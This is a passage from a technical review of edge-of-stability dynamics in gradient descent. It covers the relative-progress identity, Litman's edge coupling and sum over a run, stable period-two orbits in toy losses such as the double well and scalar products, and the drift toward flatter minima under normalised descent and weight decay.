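RP(θ) = −1 + (η/2)·D̄, where D̄ = 2∫₀¹ τ D(θ; ητg) dτ

The weights 2τ integrate to 1, so D̄ is a weighted average of the directional smoothness over the step. Relative progress is zero exactly when D̄ = 2/η.

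Relative progress cannot stay above 0 for long, because the loss would keep rising. It also cannot stay well below 0 while the run oscillates, because oscillation puts D near 2/η. This second claim requires D̄ to be close to D over the full step. Ahn and colleagues checked this at η = 2/60 by computing D at a hundred points along every fifth step, and found that D varied little.

The argument assumes that training oscillates. The non-convergence theorem partly explains the oscillation, since a run near a minimum that is too sharp has to keep moving. It does not explain why the network got near such a minimum.

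The identity does not fix the sharpness either. D̄ cannot exceed the largest sharpness on the segment between the two points, so when relative progress is near 0, the sharpness somewhere along the step must be at least about 2/η. The identity gives no matching upper limit unless the gradient points almost along u. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent at five learning rates. The median sharpness rose with the learning rate, at 0.90, 1.13, 1.25, 1.48 and 1.62 times 2/η, while the curvature along the steps stayed near or below 2/η. So 2/η describes the curvature along the steps more accurately than the sharpness at the iterates.

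### Adding up a whole run

Litman wanted to show more than what happens once a run oscillates: that gradient descent must reach 2/η in the first place, from any starting point. The analysis starts from a function of two points, which Litman calls the edge coupling:

A(x, y) = L(x) + L(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2η)

Setting the function's gradient in x to zero gives y = x − η∇L(x), the gradient descent step from x to y. Setting its gradient in y to zero gives the step from y back to x. Both gradients therefore vanish exactly at the stationary points of the loss, where x = y, and at the period-two orbits. Litman also uses the function to derive a criterion, based on third and fourth derivatives, for which orbits appear near a minimum.

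The edge coupling also yields the exact version of the descent lemma, in which a step d_k from θ_k to θ_{k+1} changes the loss by −(‖d_k‖²/2η)(2 − ηr_k), where r_k is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. This is the identity of Ahn and colleagues in other symbols, since substituting d_k = −ηg and dividing the change by η‖g‖² gives −1 + ηr_k/2. Their average of D also agrees with r_k. D over the first part of a step is the unweighted average of the curvature there, so averaging D over longer and longer parts gives the most weight to the curvature near the start. In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues published the same identity a month before Litman. They remark that directional smoothness reaches 2/η "almost by definition" once the loss stops falling steadily while the gradient remains non-zero.

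Litman's new step is to add up the formula over a run. The loss changes telescope, which leaves

Σ‖d_k‖²(2/η − r_k) = 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_K))

Let E be the sum of the squared step lengths ‖d_k‖² over the K steps. Dividing by E gives

weighted average of r_k = 2/η − 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_K))/E

where each step counts in proportion to its squared length. The total loss drop is finite, because the loss has a lower bound. If E grows without limit, the last term therefore vanishes and the average converges to 2/η, provided that the loss also stays bounded above along the run. Litman reads this as a proof that 2/η is a global attractor, which the run must visit.

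How close the formula's value is to the threshold 2/η depends on the size of E. For L = x²/2 with η = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, the threshold is 20 and the curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges smoothly, the loss drops by 0.5, and E, the sum of the squared steps, is about 0.053. The formula gives 20 − 19 = 1, which is correct but far from the threshold. The value also stays away from the threshold in any run that converges stably. If r_k stays below 2/η by at least some fixed amount c, then E is at most twice the total loss drop divided by c.

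The theorem therefore shows that either the curvature along the steps comes arbitrarily close to 2/η or the squared steps have a finite sum. It does not explain why the first should happen when training a network. Litman includes the condition on E in the theorem but omits it from the claim that training is forced to the threshold from arbitrary initialisation. Islamov and colleagues rely on the same condition when they point out that the gradient stays non-zero in practice, but this is an observation about neural networks and does not follow from the identity.

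A finite run also needs a large E, at least 10η times the loss drop, to bring the average within 10% of 2/η. Runs at low learning rates often fall far short of this. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* reports 200,000-step runs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. At the lowest rates, the sharpness fell from its initial value, the loss hardly changed, and the runs never reached the edge. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the limit of endless training, but they show that the threshold may not matter in a run of practical length.

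The average curvature can be near 2/η even when individual steps have curvature far above or below it. Litman's second theorem gives conditions under which almost all of the movement, measured by squared length, eventually has curvature within any chosen distance of 2/η. E must be unbounded, and the sum of ‖d_k‖²(r_k − 2/η) over all steps above the threshold must be finite. By the one-step formula, this sum is twice the total of all the rises in the loss. The theorem can therefore apply to a run whose loss spikes die out, but not to one whose loss keeps spiking at the same height forever.

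Curvature along the path again gives only a lower bound on sharpness. By the mean value theorem, some point on each step has curvature exactly r_k in the direction of the step, so the sharpness at that point is at least r_k. Litman describes this as exact forcing of the Hessian eigenvalue, but the eigenvalue can exceed r_k. The bound is compatible with the sharpness of 1.62 times 2/η that Lee and Lee measured.

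Litman shows that whenever the curvature averaged evenly along a step exceeds 2/η by δ, the next step is at least 1 + ηδ times as long. Steps cannot keep growing at this rate in a bounded run, so the average cannot stay above 2/η by a fixed margin indefinitely. Boundedness is an assumption here, unlike in the tanh examples, and longer steps do not by themselves lower the curvature.

Litman trained a network at four learning rates for 4,000 steps from the same starting point, and the weighted average converged to 2/η each time. Since the formula is exact, this convergence shows that E grew quickly in these runs. It is more informative to measure how nearly gradient descent retraces its steps. Litman proves that the evenly averaged curvature along a step differs from 2/η by at most ‖θ_{k+2} − θ_k‖/(η‖d_k‖). The ratio ‖θ_{k+2} − θ_k‖/‖d_k‖ was above 1 before the edge of stability and fell to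 about 0.15 there, which puts the curvature within about 7.5% of 2/η. This supports the argument of Ahn and colleagues and measures how close the steps are to a perfect reversal.

Ahn and colleagues trained a ReLU network with mini-batches of 32 and found that, at most of their checks, the expected change in the loss from one step was not negative, even though the loss fell over the whole run. For mini-batch training, Litman's sum has an additional term for the noise in the gradient. When E is large, rearranging the sum gives an expected average curvature of 2/η multiplied by the share of the squared step length that comes from the true gradient. The expected average curvature is therefore lower when the steps are noisier.

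Follow-up work has extended the edge coupling but has not yet tested the forcing claim. *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (Regis, 2026) adapts the coupling to momentum. With Polyak momentum, the coefficient 1/(2η) becomes (1 + β)/(2η), which moves the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, the value at which Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness level off. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) uses the coupling to derive two existing continuous-time models of gradient descent at the edge. One follows the midpoint of consecutive iterates and the size of the oscillation, and the other follows only the time-averaged path.

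## Stable two-step oscillation in small models

Ma and colleagues proved that an oscillation between two points is stable in one dimension when the loss flattens on both sides of its minimum. But many losses flatten on one side and steepen on the other. In June 2022 Chen and Bruna asked what shape a loss needs near its minimum for gradient descent to oscillate between two points, then looked for this oscillation in small models.

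These analyses treat two updates as a single map. Above the threshold, each update moves the parameter to the other side of the minimum, so single updates look like large jumps even when the motion has settled. Two updates return the parameter to the side where it began. In a period-two orbit they return it to the same point, so each point of the orbit is a fixed point of the two-update map.

### The condition on the derivatives

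Let f be a loss of one parameter with a minimum at x̄, and take all derivatives at x̄. Chen and Bruna proved that if f''' is not zero and

3(f''')² − f''f'''' > 0

then every point close enough to x̄ on its flatter side belongs to a period-two orbit for some learning rate slightly above 2/f''. If f''' is zero, a negative fourth derivative is sufficient.

Litman's later analysis shows where this expression comes from. Suppose the orbit jumps between m − a and m + a. Two steps cancel only if the slopes at the two ends are equal and opposite. If the curvature rises to the right of x̄, a jump centred on x̄ would meet a steeper slope on the right than on the left. The midpoint m therefore has to sit to the left of x̄, by about f'''a²/(2f''). This shift lowers the average curvature over the jump by (f''')²a²/(2f''), while the fourth derivative changes it by f''''a²/6. For small a, the average curvature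 is therefore about

f'' − a²·[3(f''')² − f''f'''']/(6f'')

and on a period-two orbit it must equal 2/η. If the bracket is positive, wider orbits have lower average curvature, so an orbit opens up as η rises past 2/f''. If the bracket is negative, small orbits exist only for η just below the threshold, and nothing near the minimum stops the growth above it.

Litman states the criterion for any number of parameters, using the average of the loss at the two ends of the jump as a function of a. The fourth-order term of this average is Q(a)/4, and orbits appear above the threshold in directions where Q is negative. In one dimension, Q(a) is −a⁴ times the bracket divided by 6f'', so the criterion reduces to Chen and Bruna's condition.

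The third derivative enters as a square, so it can only help a stable oscillation exist. For a quadratic the expression is zero, and there is no two-step orbit above the threshold. A symmetric loss has f''' = 0, so a stable oscillation requires a negative fourth derivative, which is the local form of the flattening that Ma and colleagues assumed. For the symmetric loss Sw²/2 − qw⁴/4, *Rod Flow* gives a stable oscillation with squared half-width (S − 2/η)/q, which matches the formula above.

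Chen and Bruna also applied the condition to a squared error (g(x) − y)², where g is the model's output. If g' is nonzero at the minimum, the condition becomes g'g''' < 6(g'')². Sine, tanh, the sigmoid, the exponential and several other common functions satisfy it, as do compositions of two such functions.

### A double well

Chen and Bruna's main example is f(x) = ¼(x² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1. At x = 1 the second derivative is 2 and the third and fourth derivatives are both 6, so the threshold is η = 1 and the expression in the condition equals 3·36 − 2·6 = 96. Far from its minima the loss grows like x⁴, faster than a parabola, so the subquadratic theorem does not apply.

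The slope is x³ − x, so an orbit between x and y requires

y = x − η(x³ − x)

x = y − η(y³ − y)

Adding the equations gives x³ + y³ = x + y, and dividing by x + y leaves x² − xy + y² = 1. Subtracting them and dividing by x − y gives η(x² + xy + y² − 1) = 2. Together they yield

xy = 1/η

(x + y)² = 1 + 3/η

At η = 1.1 the orbit alternates between about 1.116 and 0.815. Gradient descent started at 0.9 approaches these values, moving to 1.088, 0.868, 1.103, 0.839 and 1.112. The curvature is 2.74 at the outer point, above the threshold of 2/η ≈ 1.82, and 0.99 at the inner point, below it. The orbit is stable because the low curvature at the inner point compensates for the high curvature at the outer one.

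Two steps of gradient descent multiply a small deviation from the orbit by (1 − ηf''(x))(1 − ηf''(y)), which simplifies to 9 − 2(1 + η)². The orbit is stable when this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which holds for η between 1 and √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236. The multiplier is zero at η ≈ 1.121. For η between 1 and this value, Chen and Bruna proved that gradient descent converges to the orbit from every starting point between 0 and 1, except for a set of zero length.

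Beyond η = 1.236 the two-point orbit still exists but repels the iterates, and a four-point orbit replaces it. A qualitative change like this as a parameter varies is called a bifurcation. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how further doublings follow quickly and end in chaos, and how the iterate starts to hop between the two wells near η = 1.6. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) finds the same sequence in a family of models of different depths, with the first bifurcation at the same threshold for every depth. Convex losses can behave like this too. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues found in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) that period doubling begins at the stability threshold in logistic regression on data that no straight boundary can separate.

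### Two factors, one neuron and two matrices

The double well's minima are isolated, but those of networks are connected, so Chen and Bruna turned to ½(xy − 1)², the loss of a linear network with two layers of one neuron each. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar use the same loss in their example. The minima of this loss have sharpness x² + y² and are all unstable when η exceeds 1.

Each step multiplies the difference between the two weights by 1 + η(xy − 1), so the difference grows when xy is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. Two steps of the orbit multiply the difference by 3 − 2η, which is 0.8 at η = 1.1, so the weights become equal. Once x = y, each weight follows the double-well equation and settles into the same orbit. The proof that the difference disappears covers η between 1 and 1.5 and assumes that both weights stay positive.

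Their single-neuron result adds a ReLU and a direction to learn. The student network is v·ReLU(w·x), the target is another neuron with a unit weight vector, and the loss is averaged over inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The flattest minimum becomes unstable at η = d. If η is at most 1.1d and training starts from small, balanced weights with w at no more than a right angle to the target, the part of w perpendicular to the target decays exponentially. The network therefore learns the right direction while v and the length of w keep jumping together between the two values of the double well.

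For matrices, Chen and Bruna gave observations and a heuristic argument but no proof. They trained two square matrices Y and Z so that YZᵀ matched a symmetric target with largest eigenvalue c₁. The flattest minimum is unstable when ηc₁ exceeds 1. The runs settled into a period-two orbit for ηc₁ between 1 and 1.23 and a period-four orbit between 1.23 and 1.28, and were chaotic above that. Litman later proved part of this, showing that in two-layer linear networks a period-two orbit emerges continuously at η = 1/c₁, whatever the width of the hidden layer.

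In the matrix experiments, the second eigenvalue limited the oscillation even when only the first direction was unstable. Runs diverged when η(c₁ + c₂) exceeded about 2. The separable model of Ma and colleagues has no such limit because each direction oscillates independently.

Self-stabilisation, as Damian and colleagues formulate it, also does not cover the same learning rates. Their theory compares gradient descent with a path constrained to points of sharpness at most 2/η. Chen and Bruna point out that when η is above 1/c₁, no minimum is flat enough to meet that constraint. The constrained path therefore has no minimum to approach, while gradient descent settles into a bounded orbit. This is not evidence against self-stabilisation in ordinary networks, where flatter minima may exist.

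### Why deeper products end just below 2/η

The oscillations described so far never stop, but real networks trained to near-zero loss usually converge in the end, to points with sharpness very close to 2/η. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for the simplest loss that reproduces this behaviour. Two-factor models do not, because they converge to minima with sharpness well below 2/η.

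Zhu and colleagues found the behaviour in the product of four scalars, with loss ½(1 − xyzw)². If z starts equal to x and w equal to y, both pairs stay equal, and x and y follow gradient descent on ¼(x²y² − 1)². This is Chen and Bruna's double well with xy in place of x. The minima again lie along xy = 1, now with sharpness 2(x² + y²).

The general account comes from Gan, who studied losses of the form l(xy). Let p = xy and s = x² + y². One step of gradient descent gives

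p → p − ηs·l'(p) + η²p·l'(p)²

Near the threshold s is of order 1/η, so for small η the last term is negligible. The product p then follows gradient descent on l with an effective learning rate of ηs. If l satisfies 3(l''')² − l''l'''' > 0, a property that Gan calls product-stability, p settles into a period-two orbit. Meanwhile two steps multiply s by about

1 + 2η²l'(p_t)l'(p_{t+1})

On the orbit the two slopes have opposite signs, so s falls slowly. As the effective learning rate falls, the orbit narrows, and it closes when the sharpness reaches 2/η. The narrowing lags slightly behind the fall in s, so a little oscillation remains at the threshold and carries the run just past it. The final sharpness is approximately

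2/η − 3(l'')⁴η/α

where α is the value of 3(l''')² − l''l'''' at the minimum. For the four-scalar loss, l'' = 2 and α = 96, which gives 2/η − η/2. At η = 0.01 the run should end at 199.995, against a threshold of 200. Zhu and colleagues had proved that the final sharpness lies between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η.

With two factors, l(p) = ½(p − 1)² is a quadratic and α is zero. While ηs is above 2, nothing in l limits the oscillation of p, which grows until it has pushed s below the threshold. At that moment the oscillation is at its largest, and it keeps pushing s down while it dies away. Zhu and colleagues show the contrast in coordinates a, the distance along the valley from the minimum with sharpness exactly 2/η, and b = p − 1. Two steps on the four-scalar loss change them by approximately

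a: −4η^(3/2)·b²

b: 8√η·ab − 16b³

The cubic term pulls the run onto the parabola b² ≈ ½√η·a, which leads to the threshold. The two-factor loss has no cubic term, and its runs trace half an ellipse centred on the threshold minimum. When η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, so a run that starts with a tiny oscillation at sharpness 210 ends at roughly 190. The catapult model of Lewkowycz and colleagues is of this kind.

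Gradient descent on the four-scalar loss also goes through the bifurcations of the double well, but in reverse. If a changes slowly, the update for b is b → b(1 + 8√η·a − 16b²), and the value of a determines whether b settles or moves chaotically. A run that starts far above the threshold begins in the chaotic range. As a drifts down, b settles into a period-two orbit, which then shrinks to a point. Zhu and colleagues saw this sequence at η = 0.01 in a run that started near the boundary where training diverges. That boundary is fractal, which is one reason their theorem covers only a region around the threshold minimum.

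Product-stability holds for every loss (pⁿ − c)² with n at least 2 and c positive, which represents deeper products of scalars. It also holds for binary cross-entropy with soft labels, where the target is a probability strictly between 0 and 1 and the minimum is finite. If q is the probability that the model predicts, the quantity that must be positive is q²(1 − q)²(2 − 6q + 6q²), which is always positive. The proofs require a small η and a start near the valley. The sharpness formula also requires the starting sharpness to exceed 2/η by some margin. Gan shows a run that started too close to 2/η and ended at a different sharpness from the one the formula gives.

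### A sharpness that only falls

Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues removed some of these restrictions for scalar networks in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023). They note that the theorem of Zhu and colleagues applies only to learning rates below 10⁻¹², and they wanted a result for practical learning rates and any depth. Their loss is half the squared difference between 1 and the product of all the weights.

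They define φ(θ) as the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, would reach from θ. During training with a fixed learning rate η, the ordinary sharpness fluctuates, but φ never increases if the run starts in a certain set. The main conditions for θ to be in this set are that φ(θ) is at most 2√2/η and that a gradient step from any point on the gradient flow path through θ keeps the product of the weights within fixed positive bounds. A run that starts in this set never leaves it, so the set is an explicit example of the forward-invariant regions that Ahn and colleagues proposed.

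The proof depends on how balanced the weights are, as measured by the differences between their squares. Gradient flow preserves these differences, but a gradient descent step from inside the set shrinks them when the squares are sorted by size. With two factors, for example, each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)². At a minimum of a scalar network, the sharpness is the sum of the inverse squares of the weights, which is smaller when the weights are more equal. Each step therefore moves the run to a gradient flow path that leads to a minimum at least as flat as the previous path's.

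Gradient descent cannot normally converge to a minimum with sharpness above 2/η, so φ must eventually fall below this threshold in any run that converges. Kreisler and colleagues proved that φ then stays close to the threshold if the loss is small enough. If φ = (2 − δ)/η, with δ at most 0.4 and the loss at most δ²/200, then φ never falls below 2(1 − δ)/η and the loss decays exponentially. The loss condition matters because some runs with φ near the threshold but a large loss ended at considerably flatter points.

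### Orbits with many parameters

Mulayoff and Stich extended the local condition to many parameters. Let H be the Hessian at an isolated minimum, u its top eigenvector, and T the gradient of the sharpness there, which is also the third derivative of the loss taken twice along u. A stable period-two orbit opens just above the threshold if

3TᵀH⁻¹T − ∇⁴L[u,u,u,u] > 0

where the last term is the fourth derivative along u. The left side equals −6 times Litman's Q for a unit step along u, so the two criteria agree when only one direction becomes unstable. The first term again cannot be negative. It measures how far the oscillation displaces its own midpoint, and H⁻¹ gives flat directions the most weight because they offer the least resistance.

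On a manifold of minimisers the Hessian has zero eigenvalues and no inverse, so Gan's second paper, *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, separates motion across the manifold from motion along it. Across the manifold, the criterion applies with a pseudoinverse, which inverts H only in the directions where it is not zero. Along the manifold, two steps of gradient descent move the iterate by −ηp² times the component of T in that direction, where p is now the size of the displacement along u. The paper also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the manifold. The main theorem concerns a minimiser with sharpness exactly 2/η, a positive coefficient and a non-zero slope of sharpness along the manifold. It shows that gradient descent converges to the manifold from every point in some neighbourhood of that minimiser, including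 points beside minima that are too sharp to be stable.

The size of the coefficient matters as well as its sign. Chen and Bruna proved that their condition holds near every minimum in matrix factorisation, which seems to conflict with the overshoot that Zhu and colleagues found. For ½(xy − 1)², the left side of the criterion is 96/(x² + y²)² on the curve of minima. This is 24 at the balanced minimum but only 0.0024 at a minimum with sharpness 200, compared with about 480,000 for the four-scalar loss at the same sharpness. The two-factor orbit still exists near the sharper minimum, but it is so wide that s falls below the threshold long before the oscillation grows to that width.

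### What carries over to real networks

Several measurements suggest the local condition holds in practice. Chen and Bruna checked it in multi-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. Gan trained a tanh network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, at η = 0.05 and 0.02. The many-parameter coefficient was large and positive while the sharpness hovered around the thresholds of 40 and 100. However, the criterion is derived at a minimum, and Gan evaluated it during training, where the gradient was not zero. Networks also have many nearly flat directions, and H⁻¹ magnifies any slope of the sharpness along them. A large positive value may therefore mainly reflect these directions, along which the midpoint would take many steps to move. In a second paper, Gan acknowledges that no theory yet explains why the coefficient should be positive in practical models.

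To test the shape of the path, Zhu and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of aeroplanes and 25 of cars, with η = 0.01. The sharpness ended at 199.97, just under the threshold of 200. Near the end, the path lay mostly in the plane spanned by the oscillation and the direction of drift, and it fitted a parabola closely. This is good evidence that the four-scalar loss describes how such a run ends. But they chose two classes deliberately, because networks with more outputs usually lack a clear gap between the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the next. In Cohen and colleagues' ten-class experiments, six eigenvalues reached the threshold, and the matrix experiments show that a second large eigenvalue can turn a bounded oscillation into divergence.

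Kreisler and colleagues provide the broadest test, computing φ every 100 steps for a fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet20, each trained on 100 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each network φ fell steadily to 2/η, apart from an occasional slight rise early on, while the ordinary sharpness rose to 2/η. Gradient flow would have taken these networks to minima sharper than 2/η, and the oscillation moved them towards flatter ones. The measure does not work for cross-entropy on data that the network can classify perfectly, because the loss then has no finite minimum and φ is zero.

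The oscillation is more fragile with mini-batches. Mulayoff and Stich show that a single batch on which the oscillation is unstable can make SGD diverge in expectation, even if it is stable on the other batches.

The theory also assumes that the small models start close to a minimum that is slightly too sharp, and both of Gan's papers leave open how training gets there. Like the valley model of Ma and colleagues, the small models do not explain how a network keeps fitting its data at the edge of stability.

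## Drift toward flatter minima under modified gradient descent

In the small models, oscillation pushes training towards flatter minima, but each result depends on a specific formula for the loss. In *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022) proved that the same drift occurs for a much broader class of smooth losses whose minimisers form a manifold, but their proof required changing either the algorithm or the loss.

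Ordinary gradient descent stops oscillating and converges once it comes close enough to a minimum with sharpness below 2/η, which ends the drift. A run stays at the edge only if something keeps making its steps too large for the curvature. In real networks progressive sharpening does this, but Arora and colleagues had no general theory of progressive sharpening, so they modified gradient descent to build in the instability.

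One way is normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length:

θ → θ − η∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖

Normalised gradient descent takes steps of fixed length η. This is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of η/‖∇L‖, which grows without limit as the gradient shrinks, so the iterates cannot converge to a minimum.

The other way keeps η fixed and replaces the loss L by √L, for a loss whose minimum value is zero. At a small distance p from a minimum along u, L is about ½Sp², so √L is about |p|√(S/2). Its graph is a V, whose slope does not shrink near the minimum, so gradient descent with a fixed η eventually overshoots.

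Gradient descent can be unstable in this way even when the curvature is low at every point it visits. On L = |x|, the iterates alternate between cη and −(1 − c)η, where the curvature is zero, but each step crosses the kink at x = 0, where the curvature is infinite. Arora and colleagues therefore define the stableness of a step as η times the largest sharpness anywhere along it, and call the step unstable when this exceeds 2.

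### Normalised steps on a quadratic

The proof starts from the loss ½θᵀAθ, where the matrix A has eigenvalues S > λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. Let z = Aθ/η, the gradient divided by η. One normalised step gives

z → z − Az/‖z‖

and so multiplies the component of z along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − λᵢ/‖z‖. After enough steps, z is no longer than S. From then on, whenever ‖z‖ is at most S/2, a step multiplies the ratio between the i-th component and the component along u by

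1 − (S − λᵢ)/(S − ‖z‖)

which lies strictly between −1 and 1. The step therefore turns z towards u.

A step from a point with ‖z‖ above S/2 can turn z away from u, but the next point always has ‖z‖ within S/2. Arora and colleagues completed the proof by comparing only the points within S/2. From each such point to the next, the component of z along u never shrinks, and it grows noticeably whenever z is far from aligned with u. Because this component has an upper limit, z must eventually align with u.

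Unless the component along u becomes exactly zero at some step, the iterates end up alternating between Cηu and (C − 1)ηu, for some C between 0 and 1 that depends on the starting point. For the loss ½(a² + 0.4b²) with η = 1, a run from (0.2, 0.75) goes to (−0.355, −0.082), (0.641, 0.010) and (−0.359, 0.004), so C is about 0.64. The loss ends up alternating between two nonzero values.

This is an edge of stability whose threshold, 2 divided by the effective learning rate, changes from step to step. The gradient has length CηS at one end of the jump and (1 − C)ηS at the other, so the threshold alternates between 2CS and 2(1 − C)S, which average exactly S. Gradient descent on √L follows the same recursion after a linear change of coordinates, so it also aligns with u, but its jumps have length η√(S/2).

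### Two phases

On a general loss, normalised gradient descent with small η has two phases. In the first, it follows the path of gradient flow in steps of length η, and the loss falls. The path has a fixed length, so the iterates need about 1/η steps to come within a distance of order η of the manifold of minimisers.

In the second phase, the iterates oscillate across the manifold, in a direction close to u, while drifting slowly along the manifold. The drift per step is of order η², so covering a noticeable distance takes about 1/η² steps. At η = 0.01, the first phase takes hundreds of steps and the second tens of thousands, up to constants that depend on the loss.

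To calculate the creep, Arora and colleagues use the map Φ that sends a point θ to the minimiser that gradient flow would reach from θ. The quantity φ that Kreisler and colleagues later tracked is the sharpness at Φ(θ). Let g be the gradient divided by its length. Expanding Φ over one step gives

Φ(θ − ηg) − Φ(θ) = −η∂Φ[g] + ½η²∂²Φ[g, g] + O(η³)

The first term on the right is zero because a small step along the gradient stays, to first order, on the same gradient flow path, which leads to the same minimiser. Only the second-order term remains. In this phase g is close to u or −u, and the sign does not matter because g appears twice in that term.

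The value of ∂²Φ[u, u] comes from following gradient flow from a point displaced by p along u from a minimiser. The flow shrinks the displacement to pe^(−St) after time t. Meanwhile the loss, about ½S times the squared displacement, slopes along the manifold wherever S varies. This slope moves the point along the manifold at the rate −½p²e^(−2St)∇S, where ∇ now means the gradient along the manifold. Integrating over all t gives a total shift of −p²∇S/(4S), or −¼p²∇log S. Since this must equal ½p²∂²Φ[u, u], the drift per step of normalised descent is

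−(η²/4)∇log S

For √L, a step has length η√(S/2) instead of η. Replacing η² by η²S/2 gives

−(η²/8)∇S

Arora and colleagues illustrate the motion on (1 + x²)y², which is minimised wherever y = 0 and has sharpness 2(1 + x²) at those points. With η = 5 and a start at (14.7, −3), the first two normalised steps reduce x by 1.00 and 0.68, an average of 0.84, compared with 0.85 from the formula.

The valley drift of Ma and colleagues has the same form. Their model moves by −y²∇log S per step when it jumps between y and −y, and a jump of length η has y = η/2. Their jumps shrink to zero as the sharpness falls to 2/η, whereas normalised steps always have length η. The drift under normalised descent therefore continues until the sharpness stops varying along the manifold or the run reaches the manifold's boundary. In the example, x goes towards zero and the sharpness towards 2 for any η. So the theorem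 shows how oscillation flattens a minimum, but it does not explain why ordinary gradient descent holds the sharpness at one particular value.

The main theorems compare Φ(θ) with the continuous path defined by the drift. After a number of steps proportional to 1/η², the two differ by at most order η for normalised descent and order √η for gradient descent on √L. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over time. For normalised descent, the values of √L at two consecutive steps add up to approximately η√(S/2), which decreases as S does. All of this loss comes from the oscillation, so it falls without any improvement in the fit to the data.

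### What the proof assumes

The loss must have continuous fourth derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks. At every point of the manifold, the Hessian must have as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are directions leading off the manifold, so that the loss curves upwards in all of them. This constant-rank condition makes Φ smooth enough to expand. The largest eigenvalue must also be strictly larger than the second everywhere on the manifold, since otherwise u is ambiguous and the sharpness may have no gradient. In real networks several eigenvalues often reach the threshold, so this gap can nearly vanish.

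The third requirement is an odd one. Every η^(−0.1) steps, the algorithm adds random noise of size about η^100. At η = 0.01 this is around 10^(−200), far below the rounding error of a computer. Its purpose is to get the run out of orbits that lie along u but are very lopsided. In the quadratic example above, consider an orbit with ends at distances c and 1 − c from the minimum. Two steps multiply a small displacement in the b direction by

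1 − 0.24/(c(1 − c))

This is below −1 when c is less than about 0.14. Such an orbit is unstable, but a run exactly on it would stay there without the tiny noise, which pushes it off. The displacement then grows until the orbit becomes less lopsided. The theorem also assumes that the run enters the second phase with a large enough component along u. Arora and colleagues expect that a better proof would not need the noise, and their experiments showed the predicted behaviour without it.

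### How closely real networks followed the flow

Their first experiment trained a VGG-16 image network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, once with normalised descent and once with gradient descent on √L. They used squared error so that minimisers would exist, and replaced ReLU and max-pooling with smooth alternatives. The sharpness of L decreased over time in both runs. By the end, the gradient lay almost entirely along u and a lower bound on the stableness stayed around 2. These results agree qualitatively with the theory at ordinary learning rates, although the proofs cover only sufficiently small ones.

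A second experiment tested the drift formula itself. It started from a network with one hidden layer of 784 units, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits until the loss was about 0.004. Two runs then continued from that point. One used normalised descent with η = 0.01. The other simulated the predicted flow by repeatedly computing the gradient of the sharpness, moving along the manifold against that gradient, and taking 1,000 small gradient descent steps to return to the manifold.

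A normalised step should cover η²/4 units of flow time, so one step of the simulation corresponded to 400 steps of normalised descent. With time matched, the two runs had almost identical curves for sharpness, the trace of the Hessian, test loss and test accuracy. Their parameters also stayed close throughout, which is stronger evidence for the formula because different points on the manifold could share the same sharpness. But the test used a small network and started with the loss already small, so it checks only the second phase.

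The main limitation Arora and colleagues name is that their analysis applies only close to the manifold of minimisers, whereas in practice the edge of stability and the control of sharpness begin much sooner. Cohen and colleagues found that learning rates small enough for training to reach the manifold before the edge would be impractical for standard networks. Arora and colleagues suggest that extending the analysis from √L to L itself will probably require a new understanding of the losses that arise in deep learning.

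### Weight decay as a built-in drive

A month later, Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) analysed ordinary gradient descent with weight decay on networks with normalisation layers in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*. They assume that the loss is scale-invariant, meaning that rescaling all the weights together leaves it unchanged. Standard image networks need minor changes to satisfy this for every parameter.

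When the loss is scale-invariant, the gradient is perpendicular to θ and proportional to 1/‖θ‖, and the Hessian is proportional to 1/‖θ‖². Scaling up the weights therefore lowers the ordinary sharpness S(θ) without changing what the network computes. Lyu and colleagues therefore measure the spherical sharpness, which is the sharpness at the point ω = θ/‖θ‖ on the unit sphere and equals ‖θ‖²S(θ).

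With weight decay of strength κ, the update is

θ → (1 − ηκ)θ − η∇L(θ)

Dividing by the length of θ shows what happens to the direction ω. It takes a gradient step on the sphere with an effective learning rate

η̃ = η/((1 − ηκ)‖θ‖²)

and then returns to unit length. Because the gradient is perpendicular to θ, Pythagoras' theorem gives the change in length:

‖θ‖² → (1 − ηκ)²‖θ‖² + η²‖∇L(θ)‖²

Weight decay shrinks the norm of the weights, while gradient steps increase it. Near a minimiser the gradient is small, so the norm shrinks and the effective learning rate η̃ rises. With the learning rate η = 0.1 and weight decay κ = 0.0005 that Lyu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, η̃ would double in about 6,900 steps if the gradient were negligible. It keeps rising until 2/η̃ falls to the spherical sharpness, which happens when the ordinary sharpness reaches 2/η. The direction ω then becomes unstable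 and starts to oscillate along u.

The oscillation then regulates the learning rate. Let p be the displacement of ω from the manifold along u. The gradient at ω has length |p|S(ω), and η̃S(ω) is close to 2, so one step changes log η̃ by approximately

2ηκ − 4p²

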